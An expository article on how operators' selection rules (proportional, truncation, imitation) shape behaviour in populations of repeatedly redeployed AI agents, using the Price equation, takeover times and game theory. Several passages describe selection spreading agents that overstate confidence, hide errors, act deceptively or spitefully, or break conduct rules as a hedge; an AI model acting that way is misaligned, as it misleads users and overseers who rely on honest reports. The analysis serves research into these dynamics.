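# How selection rules shape the norms of AI agents that are repeatedly redeployed

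## What a selection regime is and how AI agents come under one

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model (LLM), that carries out a task by taking actions such as searching, writing code, negotiating or filing reports. Firms typically deploy an agent, measure its performance, and then keep, copy, alter or drop it. They then deploy the retained and new agents together and measure again. Each cycle of deployment, scoring and replacement is a generation. The selection regime is the full rule that determines the agents in the next generation from the scores in the current one.

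What happens to a population of agents depends on both their scores and how the operator uses those scores. Two firms could run identical agents on the same task and record the same scores, yet see different behaviours spread, because one firm drops the bottom half every month while the other copies agents in proportion to their scores.

A norm is something that most agents in a population do towards one another, such as sharing, reporting honestly or punishing cheats. Admitting errors to other agents is a norm if nearly all of them do it, not just one, and the agents can then plan around it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for firms whose agents deal with other firms' agents, lists among its risk factors that such informal patterns become hard to change once enough agents follow them, and may persist after the agents that introduced them have gone.

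### What a population needs in order to evolve

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) contains the most widely cited statement of the conditions for selection. Individuals must differ, the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring must resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) applies these conditions to language-model agents under the names variation, selection and transmission. Agents vary because their base models and prompts differ. Users and developers favour the agents that do their job better. Behaviour passes from an older model to a newer one, or from agent to agent through the text they read.

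Selection does not require genes. Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open and named culture as one that would work. Selection does not require scarcity either. If two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still becomes a larger share of the population. In the same way, an agent that customers copy faster than others can come to dominate a growing market even if nobody deletes any agents.

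Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) refines this recipe in ways that matter for software. A trait can evolve even if fitness is not heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, whether or not height helps that generation. New variants may also arise by design, so a developer who edits a prompt to improve it still supplies variation, though selection then explains less of the outcome. Removal without copying is not enough. A developer who deletes the ten worst of twenty agents and adds none changes the mix only once.

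Operators copy different things in different cases. The simplest is a prompt. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a market in which every agent runs the same model. The agents differ only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each task, and a new agent inherits only that prompt. Operators can also copy the code around the model, which determines what tools the agent has and when it uses them. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents rewrite their own code, test the new versions and keep the successful changes for later generations.

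Selection affects model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, less directly. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), a model attempts a batch of tasks and an external checker discards the failures. The researchers then fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, on the attempts that passed, along with those saved from earlier generations. If several attempts solve the same task, they keep only the best one. Selection therefore acts on the model's outputs, and training on the ones that were kept makes the next model more likely to produce similar outputs.

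Lo and Zhao also distinguish two ways improvements can pass from one generation to the next. In Darwinian evolution, each lineage's behaviour stays fixed, and the population changes only because the better-adapted lineages multiply. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. Software allows both. An agent might add a lesson to its own instructions, and its copies would then start from the amended text. The population would adapt even if nobody dropped an agent, so change across generations is not by itself evidence of selection.

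### Who does the selecting

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares ordinary training, which adjusts a model's weights step by step towards an objective, to the growth of a single organism. In this analogy, survival and reproduction correspond to the choices developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, ban or copy.

Those choices are made at different times, but experimenters have to model them as happening together. Vallinder and Hughes have agents play a donation game for ten generations and discard the poorer half between generations. They say this step can represent users who notice that their agent is doing worse than their peers' and switch to a new one, or a provider that changes the prompting strategy or base model behind its underperforming agents. They acknowledge that real releases and users' decisions are not synchronized.

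Biologists make the same simplification. Generations make literal sense for annual plants but hardly any for people, and Godfrey-Smith shows that counting by generation can hide differences in how fast types reproduce. Suppose every individual of types A and B splits into two, but A takes one day and B takes two. Type A then doubles daily, while type B grows by a factor of only about 1.41 a day. Likewise, an agent that its operator copies weekly will multiply faster than one copied quarterly, even if both leave the same number of copies each time. Counting copies per generation works when the copying cycles are about the same length.

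Customers also copy one another. A business that sees a rival's agent close more sales may adopt the same agent, or as much of its prompt as it can reconstruct. No central party sets a cut-off or even sees all the scores. Corrêa and colleagues observe that people tend to publish a model's answer when it is correct and to put generated code into their projects when it works. If developers later gather that material from the web as training data, the users have unintentionally done the selecting. In systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents do part of the selecting themselves by testing their own variants.

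### From scores to copies

A score is an agent's measured performance, such as its payoff in a game, its accuracy, a user rating or a profit. Fitness is the expected number of copies the agent leaves in the next generation. The two are easy to confuse because many mathematical models of evolution apply costs and benefits directly to fitness. *Selection methods regulate evolution of cooperation in digital evolution* (Lichocki, Floreano and Keller, 2014) separates them. In its simulated populations, an individual first earns a performance score, and a "selection method" then converts the scores into offspring. That conversion is central to any selection regime, and three forms of it recur in work on AI agents.

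**Proportional selection** gives each agent copies in proportion to its score. If agent $i$ scores $s_i$, its expected share of the next generation is

$$\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

The formula needs scores that are never negative, so an operator who scores by profit has to do something about the loss-makers first.

**Truncation selection** removes every agent below a cut-off and copies the survivors equally. With $K$ survivors, the expected share of agent $i$ is

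$$\frac{1}{K} \text{ if agent } i \text{ is above the cut-off, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The cut-off may be a fixed fraction of the population, like the top half in Vallinder and Hughes's design, or a fixed score. In Pilgrim and colleagues' design, an agent goes bankrupt and is removed when its balance drops below zero, whatever the others earn. But each replacement descends from one of the five most profitable survivors, so a single design can use a fixed score for removal and a ranking for replacement.

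**Payoff-biased imitation** needs no one in charge. Agents, or the people who run them, look at others and copy those who score higher. The usual formula is the pairwise comparison rule, also called the Fermi rule after a function from statistical physics. Agent $i$ meets a randomly chosen agent $j$ and takes over its behaviour with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta\,(s_j-s_i)\right)}.$$

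The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the gap in scores affects copying. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, which defines the process, likens $\beta$ to an inverse temperature, with copying nearly random in a hot population. At $\beta=0$ selection is random, as *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) sets out, and for small $\beta$ the probability of copying rises linearly with the gap (it is roughly $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\beta}{4}(s_j-s_i)$). When $\beta$ is very large, an agent copies practically any higher scorer it meets and no lower one. The exact curve is a convention, and *Universality of weak selection* (2010) treats the Fermi function as one of a family of rules in which the chance of imitation rises with the payoff difference. An agent can also decline to copy, so that a meeting ends with no change, and *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) lists this option as a feature of the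 process.

### Five agents under different rules

The table shows the expected share of the next generation, in percent, for each of five agents that score 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. In the two Fermi rows, each agent meets one other agent chosen at random, and all agents decide at the same time.

| Rule | Scores 10 | Scores 8 | Scores 6 | Scores 4 | Scores 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional selection | 33 | 27 | 20 | 13 | 7 |
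| Truncation, top two kept | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone copies the best | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fermi rule, β = 0.1 | 25 | 22 | 20 | 18 | 15 |
| Fermi rule, β = 1 | 39 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 1 |

Copying only the best agent is the most extreme form of imitation, and it assumes that everyone can see every score. If agents meet in pairs instead, the top agent's share of the population is only 40 percent after one round, even with a very large $\beta$, because most of the others met someone else.

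The rules also differ in that proportional selection depends on the ratios between scores, the Fermi rule on the differences, and top-two truncation only on the ranking. Adding 10 points to every score flattens the proportional shares to 25, 22.5, 20, 17.5 and 15 percent, but does not change the results of the other two rules. Doubling every score does not change the proportional shares, but under the Fermi rule it has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

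This matters for norms when following one lowers an agent's score. Suppose the agent that scores 8 starts warning the others about faulty data, which lowers its own score by one point and doesn't affect theirs. Under proportional selection, its share falls from 27 to 24 percent. Under top-two truncation, it still ranks second and loses nothing. If the warnings instead lower its score by three points, its proportional share falls to 19 percent, a moderate penalty, but under truncation it drops behind the agent scoring 6 and leaves no copies.

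These shares are all expected values, so the actual shares can differ. In Lichocki and colleagues' simulations, the computer draws each member of the new population independently. With five places and a one-in-three chance at each, the best agent in the example would get none of them about 13 percent of the time. Biologists call this kind of chance variation drift, and its effect is largest in small populations.

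### What else belongs to a regime

*Selection strength* is how much a given difference in score changes the number of copies. It is set by $\beta$ under the Fermi rule and by the fraction of agents kept under truncation. Dropping only the worst of five agents is mild selection, and keeping only the best is the strongest possible.

The *comparison group* is the set of agents against which an operator judges a score. The agent scoring 6 ranks first in a group with those scoring 4 and 2, but last in a group with the other two. In tournament selection, another method that Lichocki and colleagues compare, the group is a handful of agents drawn at random, and the best of them is copied. With a fixed passing score there is in effect no group. A pass mark of 5 keeps three of the five agents today and would keep all five if the other two reached it, whereas a top-two rule drops three however good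 they become. Under the top-two rule, the agent scoring 6 can also gain a place by spoiling the work of the agent scoring 8, which would gain it nothing under the pass mark. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists selection on relative performance as one setting that might favour deceptive or spiteful agents, since one agent's loss becomes another's gain.

The *unit of selection* is whatever the operator keeps or copies as a whole, which may be a prompt, an agent, a team, or a base model. Lewontin pointed out that his principles hold equally well if "individual" is replaced with "population". If the agents scoring 10 and 2 work as one pair and those scoring 8 and 6 as another, an operator who keeps the pair with the higher total loses the best agent of the five. Selection at one level can also work against selection at another. One of Lewontin's examples is a mutant particle in the fungus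 *Aspergillus* that displaces the normal kind inside a cell but kills any fungus that carries only the mutant kind. Philosophers of biology use "replicator" for a thing that makes copies of itself and "interactor" for a thing that meets the environment as a cohesive whole, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*. When a customer rates a support team and the developer then reuses the team's prompts, the team is the interactor and the prompts are the replicators.

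The last requirement is *fidelity*, or how closely copies resemble their parents. The resemblance can be weak, since Godfrey-Smith requires only that parent and offspring be more alike than two individuals picked at random from different generations. Language models copy loosely by that standard. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, a model is instructed to vary the parent's prompt as it rewrites it, and in Vallinder and Hughes's game, each new agent receives the survivors' strategies as advice and modifies them. The model may also introduce a bias of its own. If it tends to make every prompt a little longer or a little kinder, prompts will drift that way under any selection rule, including one that ignores the scores. Researchers can check for this drift with a neutral control, a run with the same copying and variation in which survival is random. Pilgrim and colleagues remove two agents at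 random each round and also choose the replacements' parents at random, so any remaining trend comes from the copying or from chance.

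## The mathematics of selection when agents do not affect one another's scores

Suppose that each agent's score depends on its own behaviour and on luck, but not on what the other agents do. The average behaviour of the population can then change for two reasons: some agents leave more copies than others, and copies may differ from their parents. George Price found an equation that separates these two effects exactly.

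### The Price equation

Let $z_i$ be any measurable trait of agent $i$, such as the length of its reports. Let $w_i$ be its relative fitness, meaning its number of copies divided by the average number, so that $w$ averages 1 across the population. Let $\Delta z_i$ be the difference between the agent's copies and the agent itself. The change in the average trait from one generation to the next is

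$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z).$$

The trait's average changes by the covariance between fitness and the trait, plus the average change made in copying, weighting each agent by how many copies it leaves. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) calls the first term selection and the second transmission.

The proof starts with the new average, which is $\operatorname{E}(w(z+\Delta z))$ because each agent counts in proportion to its number of copies. Subtracting the old average, $\operatorname{E}(z)$, leaves $\operatorname{E}(wz)-\operatorname{E}(z)+\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$. Since $w$ averages 1, the first two terms equal $\operatorname{E}(wz)-\operatorname{E}(w)\operatorname{E}(z)$, which is the covariance of $w$ and $z$.

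Because the equation follows from definitions alone, it holds under every selection regime and predicts nothing by itself. Some critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that a child learning football needs to know exactly this. The equation is useful for comparing regimes because it separates the covariance from the transmission term. Suppose that two operators use the same copying process and that it shifts the trait by the same amount for every agent. The transmission term is then equal for both, so any systematic difference between their results after one generation must come from the covariance. If the shift varies from agent to agent, the selection rule also affects the transmission term, because it determines which agents' copies count most.

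Selection can also change a trait that the operator doesn't score. Suppose the five agents from before, with scores of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, overstate their confidence in 50, 40, 20, 30 and 10 percent of their reports. The average is 30 percent, and nobody measures it. Because overstatement is correlated with score, proportional selection raises the average to 36 percent in one generation. Keeping only the top two agents raises it to 45 percent, an increase two and a half times as large.

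Transmission can offset the effect of selection. If the model that rewrites the prompts lowers the trait by six percentage points in every copy, the average stays at 30 percent under proportional selection but still rises to 39 percent under the top-two rule.

Different causes can produce the same covariance between a trait and fitness. Customers may reward confident reports, one line in a prompt may cause both the confidence and the good work, or the match may be an accident in a population of only five. Price showed that the covariance equals the slope of the best-fitting straight line of fitness against the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait. Selection therefore does not change the trait's average if the slope is zero or if all agents have the same trait value. As Gardner stresses, this holds however badly the line fits, so the relation between trait and fitness need not be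 linear. An operator could therefore measure a dozen unscored habits and work out, before copying any agents, which habits the next round will spread.

Chance makes a single run hard to interpret. To remove luck in survival from the selection term, Gardner defines fitness as an agent's expected number of copies. In a neutral control, all agents have the same expected fitness, so the expected covariance between fitness and any trait is zero. Any trend across many such runs therefore comes from transmission.

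### How fast each rule works

The score is itself a trait, so the equation also gives the speed at which selection raises it. Under proportional selection an agent's relative fitness is its score divided by the mean score, and the covariance becomes

$$\Delta \bar s = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\bar s}.$$

This is closely related to R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem", which relates the gain in fitness to the variance in fitness. *The Price Equation Program* derives that theorem from the same equation. For the five agents, the variance is 8 and the mean is 6, so the mean rises by 8/6, or about 1.33 points, while the top-two rule raises it by 3.

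Truncation is easiest to study when scores follow a normal distribution. If the operator keeps a fraction $p$ and the cut-off lies $x$ standard deviations from the mean, the survivors' mean exceeds the old mean by $i$ standard deviations, where

$$i = \frac{\phi(x)}{p}$$

and $\phi(x)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off. Biologists know the rise in the mean as the selection differential, the name that *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* gives to Price's covariance term. Dividing it by the standard deviation gives the selection intensity. Computer scientists use this number to predict how many steps a population needs to become uniform, as Cantú-Paz, in *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps*, explains.

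The table compares the rules when scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, assuming that copies score exactly as their parents did.

| Rule | Selection intensity | Rise in mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional selection | 0.10 | 1 |
| Drop the lowest tenth | 0.20 | 2 |
| Keep the top half | 0.80 | 8 |
| Keep the top fifth | 1.40 | 14 |
| Keep the top hundredth | 2.67 | 27 |

Proportional selection is weak here because the scores differ little relative to their size. Even an operator who removes only the worst tenth selects about twice as strongly. Returns diminish when selection is already strict. Going from the top fifth to the top hundredth discards nineteen out of twenty survivors but less than doubles the gain. Each round also reduces the variation that the next round depends on. Keeping the top half of a normal distribution shrinks the standard deviation to about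 60 percent of its former value, so the second round gains less than the first unless copying adds new variants. In a 1995 mathematical comparison of selection schemes, Blickle and Thiele derived both the intensity and this loss of diversity for each scheme.

A second measure of speed, takeover time, comes from work on genetic algorithms, which are programs that search for good solutions by copying and varying candidates. Rudolph defines it as the expected number of rounds until a population that began with a single best individual consists entirely of copies of that individual. Goldberg and Deb introduced the idea in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, where they calculated the time until the best type holds all but one of $n$ places under selection alone, with no new variants.

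For $n$ individuals whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they found a takeover time under proportional selection of about $n\ln n$ generations. Under tournament selection with $s$ individuals in each tournament, it is

$$\frac{\ln n+\ln(\ln n)}{\ln s}.$$

With 256 individuals, that comes to about 1,400 generations for proportional selection and between 10 and 11 for tournaments of two. Goldberg and Deb did not analyse truncation, but under a top-half rule the best type doubles each generation, so copies of a single agent fill all 256 places in eight generations. Under a top-fifth rule, they do so in four.

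The huge figure for proportional selection depends on the best individual having close rivals. Goldberg and Deb also looked at a population of 200 in which one individual scores 1.5 times as much as each of the others, which are identical. Their formula gives a takeover in about 26 generations. Proportional selection slows down in the last stretch, when all the remaining individuals are nearly as good as the best.

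A fast takeover can harm norms in ways the scores do not show. When one lineage fills every place, all of its habits become universal, including those that have nothing to do with its success. If the best of 256 agents also happens to hide its errors, a top-half rule makes hiding errors the norm in eight generations. Slower rules leave more time for a variant with the same skill and better habits to appear. Goldberg and Deb worried about the technical form of this problem, in which a population settles on an early leader before better combinations can form.

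Random survival also makes a population uniform eventually, but more slowly. The fact that all the agents share a habit is therefore weak evidence that selection favoured it, particularly in a small population. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, propose a "noise takeover time" as one measure of this random drift.

### Changing the units of the score

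Operators often change how they score agents without meaning to change anything else. They may add a flat bonus for finishing a task, or report profit in cents instead of dollars. As the example of the five agents showed, proportional selection depends on the ratios between scores, truncation on their order, and the Fermi rule on their differences, so the same change can affect selection under one rule but not another.

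| Change to every score | Proportional selection | Truncation, fixed fraction kept | Fermi rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 100 | Nearly stops | No effect | No effect |
| Multiply by 100 | No effect | No effect | Selection 100 times as strong |

Adding 100 to the scores of the five agents gives 110, 108, 106, 104 and 102. Their proportional shares of the next generation then lie between 19.2 and 20.8 percent, and the mean rises by 0.075 points instead of 1.33. The same thing happens with customer ratings when nearly everybody gives between four and five stars, so an operator who copies agents in proportion to such ratings selects only very weakly.

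If all scores are positive, squaring them or taking their logarithms also has no effect on who survives truncation by a fixed fraction, but it does change the results of proportional selection. Goldberg and Deb show that raising evenly spread scores to the power $c$ cuts the takeover time by about a factor of $c$, which is why programmers often rescale scores before using proportional selection. With a fixed pass mark of 5, adding 100 to every score makes everyone pass.

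Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, use the Fermi rule's response to a multiplier to explain why the size of payoffs can matter in populations that imitate at random. They contrast it with the replicator equation, a standard continuous-time model of selection in which each type grows at a rate equal to its score minus the average, so multiplying all scores only makes the same changes happen faster. An added constant cancels in the replicator equation. In generation-by-generation proportional selection, which is sometimes treated as interchangeable with it, a multiplier cancels and an added constant slows change.

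All of this assumes that the agents behave the same after the change. Han and colleagues found that language models may not. They had five commercial models, each paired with itself, play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The versions of the game differed only in a multiplier on the payoffs, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. Across these versions, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27 to 91 percent of its moves, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 37 and 45 percent. An operator who shows agents their scores in new units may therefore change how the agents behave as well as how they are selected.

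### Luck that each agent draws separately

So far, each agent's score has been fixed. Real scores vary from one deployment to the next, and some ways of working make them vary more. Imagine two types of coding agent. Careful agents test their changes before submitting them and score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Gamblers submit bold changes untested and score 48 on average, with a standard deviation of 15. Scores are normally distributed, and the random variation in each agent's score is independent of the others'. Copies inherit their parent's type but not the random part of its score. The population starts with equal numbers of each type.

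| Rule | Careful agents kept (%) | Gamblers kept (%) | Gamblers in next generation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 40 | 98 | 70 | 42 |
| Keep the top half | 54 | 46 | 46 |
| Proportional selection | – | – | 49 |
| Keep the top fifth | 11 | 29 | 73 |
| Cut-off at 60 | 2.3 | 21 | 90 |

These rows differ only in the selection rule. At least in a large population, proportional selection responds only to the average score, so it slightly favours careful agents. A lenient cut-off favours them more because it punishes bad luck. Under a strict cut-off, which rewards good luck, the practice of testing one's work disappears from the population. When the top fifth is kept each time, gamblers make up 99 percent of the population after three rounds.

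The switch comes at a cutoff score of 51, where both types have a 42 percent chance of surviving. So an operator who keeps fewer than 42 percent of the agents favours gamblers whatever the current mix, and one who keeps more favours careful agents.

The strict operator also ends up with worse agents. As gamblers take over, the population's average score falls from 49 to 48. This decline would be easy to miss, because the survivors, the top fifth of a population of gamblers, average 69. Their copies average only 48, since the survivors' luck does not pass on. This 21-point drop appears in the transmission term of the Price equation. Any estimate of progress based on the survivors' own scores includes this luck.

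Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) show in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* that winner-take-all copying does not always select for risk-takers. In their main model, a very large population splits at random into groups of $m$. Each player draws an outcome from the lottery that its type always chooses, and the player with the highest outcome produces all $m$ of the group's offspring. They call a lottery favoured if the probability that one of the players choosing it wins exceeds those players' share of the group, whatever the mix, and they prove that a favoured lottery takes over the population.

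In one of the paper's examples, a safe lottery always pays 1, while a risky one pays 0.25 with probability two thirds and 2.5 with probability one third, so it also averages 1. When players meet in pairs, the safe type wins two thirds of the contests between the two types and takes over. The risky type does better in larger groups, because a single high draw among several risky players beats every safe one. By the same arithmetic, it wins more than its share in groups of five or more. For the careful agents and the gamblers, the advantage switches at a smaller group size. A gambler wins 45 percent of the time against one careful agent. Against two, it wins about 38 percent of the time, which is more than its one-third share.

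According to Dekel and Scotchmer, large groups favour a fatter upper tail. One lottery "tail dominates" another if it has the better chance of exceeding every outcome above some level. The gamblers' lottery does so above 51, despite its lower mean. James March reached a similar result for firms in 1991. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) summarises his finding that, as the number of competitors grows, the top performer is likely to be the firm with the most variable results, regardless of its average.

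The result weakens when the whole population competes for one prize, as when everyone copies the single best agent. Dekel and Scotchmer describe two lotteries that each pay 2 half the time. The rest of the time, one pays 1 and the other pays 0. In a large population somebody always draws a 2 and ties are broken at random, so the lower payoffs never matter. The population switches back and forth between the two types, although one is plainly better. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that, with a large population and rare mutations, one type prevails in this setting if its lottery can pay more than the other's ever does. Copying the top scorer on a benchmark with a maximum score has the same weakness, because once many agents can reach the maximum, the choice among them is arbitrary.

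### Whether the best performers are worth copying

In the same example, as an agent's score rises, the expected score of its copies rises at first and then falls. When half the agents are careful and half are gamblers, an agent that scored 52 is probably careful (the odds are about three to one), and its copies have an expected score of 49.5. An agent that scored 65 has a 94 percent chance of being a gambler, and its copies have an expected score of 48.1.

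Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu proposed a model in 2012 in which this happens for another reason. *A normative theory of luck* describes performance in the model as depending on merit and on how strongly early success feeds on itself, for instance through word of mouth. If merit varies less than this reinforcement does, the top performers are mainly those whose early luck was amplified most, and the second tier has higher expected merit. The paper illustrates the pattern with 8,297 musical acts in the American charts between 1980 and 2008. After an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked between 40 and 45 on average, while acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted next single. The chart data fit the model but do not prove its mechanism, since a top-20 hit may change an act's next single in other ways. For agents, the analogous case would be a marketplace that shows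 highly rated agents to more customers, so that early ratings partly determine later ones.

Luck can also persist across rounds of selection. In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms, each with a skill of 1 or 0 and a luck term drawn on entry and kept for life. Each period, newcomers with a 50 percent chance of being skilled replaced the lowest-scoring tenth. The share of skilled firms rose steadily when luck was normally distributed. When luck followed a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are fairly common, the share rose at first and then fell back towards 50 percent.

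The reason is that the score a firm needs to survive rises from modest in the early rounds to enormous after many rounds. With the heavy-tailed distribution in this simulation, a skilled firm is twice as likely as an unskilled one to score above 1 but only 1 percent more likely to score above 100, so one point of skill makes almost no difference in later rounds. Under the normal distribution, the advantage keeps growing as the required score rises, and a skilled firm is about 43 times as likely to score above 4.

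When Denrell and colleagues let firms redraw their luck each period, the skilled share rose throughout under both distributions, because surviving many independent tests is good evidence of skill. New firms in the simulation are drawn afresh rather than copied from survivors, so it shows the effect of removal without inheritance. It applies most directly to a company that retires weak agents and commissions new ones from scratch. If some agents were assigned easy customers at launch and kept them, the longest-serving agents would not necessarily be the best ones to copy for the next batch. Reassigning customers at random before each round of scoring would redraw this luck each time, so that long service would again be good evidence of skill.

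### Luck that hits every copy at once

In all these examples, one agent's bad luck doesn't affect its siblings. The mathematics changes if siblings share the same luck. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) consider a lineage, meaning all the copies of one agent, whose members must each choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task action in 80 percent of generations and the conduct action in the other 20 percent, and within a generation it rewards the same action for every copy. Those that took the rewarded action leave $m$ copies each, and the others leave none.

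A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which pays off 80 percent of the time. But a lineage in which every copy does this disappears the first time the environment rewards conduct, on average after five generations. The lineage can protect itself by mixing. If a share $f$ of its members takes the task action, it grows by a factor of $mf$ in a task generation and $m(1-f)$ in a conduct generation. These factors multiply over time, so long-run growth depends on the average of their logarithms. With $p$ as the frequency of task generations, that is

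$$\log m + p\log f + (1-p)\log(1-f),$$

which is highest at $f=p$. The best lineage sends 80 percent of its copies to the task and 20 percent to the rule. Each member then gets its reward only 68 percent of the time ($0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2$). Gamblers know the same principle as Kelly betting, in which a bettor who wants wealth to grow fastest divides the stake among the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities.

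Brennan and colleagues measure the cost of any other mixture by its growth regret, the growth rate it gives up compared with the best one:

$$p\log\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}.$$

This expression is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when $f=p$ and stays small when $f$ is close to $p$. A lineage that sends 95 percent of its copies to the task has a regret of 0.14, which leaves it about a quarter the size of the best lineage after ten typical generations. As $f$ approaches 1, the regret grows without limit.

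Someone who observed only a few task generations in a row would conclude the opposite, because the task-only lineage grows 25 percent faster than the mixed one in each of them and is 2.4 times as large after four. Selection in a test environment that scores only task completion therefore favours the policy that dies out once the agents meet people who sometimes reward conduct. Any policy that always takes one action in a situation where the environment sometimes rewards the other also dies out, including a policy that weighs both objectives and then always takes the action it rates higher. Where people never reward the task action, its best share is zero, so the model allows for firm prohibitions as well as trade-offs.

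The paper also covers how an agent could arrive at the right mixture. Fixed weights on the two objectives can fail because, if the task has any positive weight, the probability of choosing it approaches one as its value grows, even where people never reward it. An agent that counts how often people reward each action converges on those frequencies. Later training can reverse what the agent has learned, but this takes longer the more experience it has stored. Suppose an agent starts with one imaginary observation of each kind and then sees 100 rewards for conduct and none for the task. It would need 100 task-only rewards before it chose the task half the time. An agent that forgets old observations would reach that point sooner.

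These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If each copy faced its own independent state, luck would average out across the lineage, and always choosing the task would again be best. Brennan and colleagues calculate that when all copies share the same state in only half of the generations, the best share is 0.88. The results depend just as much on the assumption that copies taking the wrong action leave no offspring. In the 80/20 example, if those copies left at least a quarter as many offspring as the others, mixing would have no advantage and the task-only policy would be best. The model also assumes that states are independent from one generation to the next and that the lineage is large enough for $f$ to be an exact share.

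In some deployments, the same bad luck could plausibly eliminate every copy of an agent. A regulator might ban a model family after one kind of violation, or a platform might remove all copies at the same time. This is less plausible where each customer judges its own agent, a case that Brennan and colleagues say needs no hedge. Extinction also depends on the rule for filling places. An operator who always keeps the top half of a single lineage will keep half of it even when every copy has made the same mistake, so extinction requires a fixed standard for survival or a rival lineage whose agents chose differently.

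The growth-optimal lineage is also not well behaved in any ordinary sense. Whenever the environment rewards following the rule, 80 percent of the lineage's copies have just broken it. The mixture survives because it hedges. It matches what people reward, which Brennan and colleagues distinguish from what people ought to value.

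## The mathematics of selection when each agent's score depends on the others

Most norms concern how agents treat one another, so an agent's score usually depends on who else is in the population. An agent that refuses to back down in disputes scores well among agents that give way and poorly among others like itself. As the mix of agents changes, so do the scores, and a behaviour can lose its advantage by spreading. George Price, who devised the Price equation, and the biologist John Maynard Smith founded evolutionary game theory, the study of this kind of selection, in the 1970s.

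### Proportional selection in a game

The basic model is the replicator equation. Let $x_i$ be the share of agents of type $i$, $\pi_i$ their average score against the current population, and $\bar\pi$ the average score of all agents. The share then changes at the rate

$$\dot x_i = x_i(\pi_i-\bar\pi),$$

so a type spreads for as long as it scores above the average. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, give the equation two readings. Agents may reproduce at a rate proportional to their scores, or they may imitate better performers with a probability proportional to the expected gain.

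With two types of agent, there are four possible cases. If one type scores higher in every mix, as defectors do in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, it takes over. If each type scores higher when it is common, the outcome depends on the starting mix. Admitting errors could work this way, if it raises an agent's score only when others admit theirs. If each type scores higher when it is rare, the population settles at a mix in which both score the same. If the two types always score the same, selection has no effect.

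The standard example of a stable mixture is the Hawk-Dove game. Suppose two agents contest a prize worth 7. Two doves split it, and a dove gives way to a hawk. Two hawks fight until one wins the prize and the other loses 10. Each agent also receives a flat 5 per contest, which keeps the average scores positive.

| Average score of | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 3.5 | 12 |
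| Dove | 5 | 8.5 |

If a share $p$ of the population are hawks, hawks average $12-8.5p$ and doves average $8.5-3.5p$. Both average 6.05 when 70 percent of the population are hawks. Hawks score higher below that share, and doves score higher above it.

This mixture is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can score higher by changing only its own strategy. A population of only hawks is not an equilibrium, because a single dove would score 5 while the hawks scored 3.5.

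Biologists use a stricter idea, the evolutionarily stable strategy. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) define it as a strategy that no mutant can outperform once the whole population plays it. In the usual formal version for large populations, the strategy must score higher against itself than a mutant scores against it. If those scores tie, the strategy must score higher against the mutant than the mutant scores against another mutant. Playing hawk 70 percent of the time meets these conditions. Against this strategy, pure hawks and pure doves each score 6.05, the same as the strategy scores against itself. But it scores 3.95 against a hawk, where another hawk scores 3.5, and 10.95 against a dove, where another dove scores 8.5.

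### Copying in proportion to the gap

A population can follow the replicator equation even if no operator hands out copies. Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, looked for the best way to copy others when payoffs are uncertain. Each individual in the model sees what one other individual did and earned in the latest round, and remembers nothing older. Schlag wanted a rule that never lowers expected payoffs, whatever the odds attached to each action. The best such rule is never to copy anyone who did worse, and to copy someone who did better with probability

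$$\frac{s_j-s_i}{\omega-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\omega$ are the lowest and highest possible payoffs.

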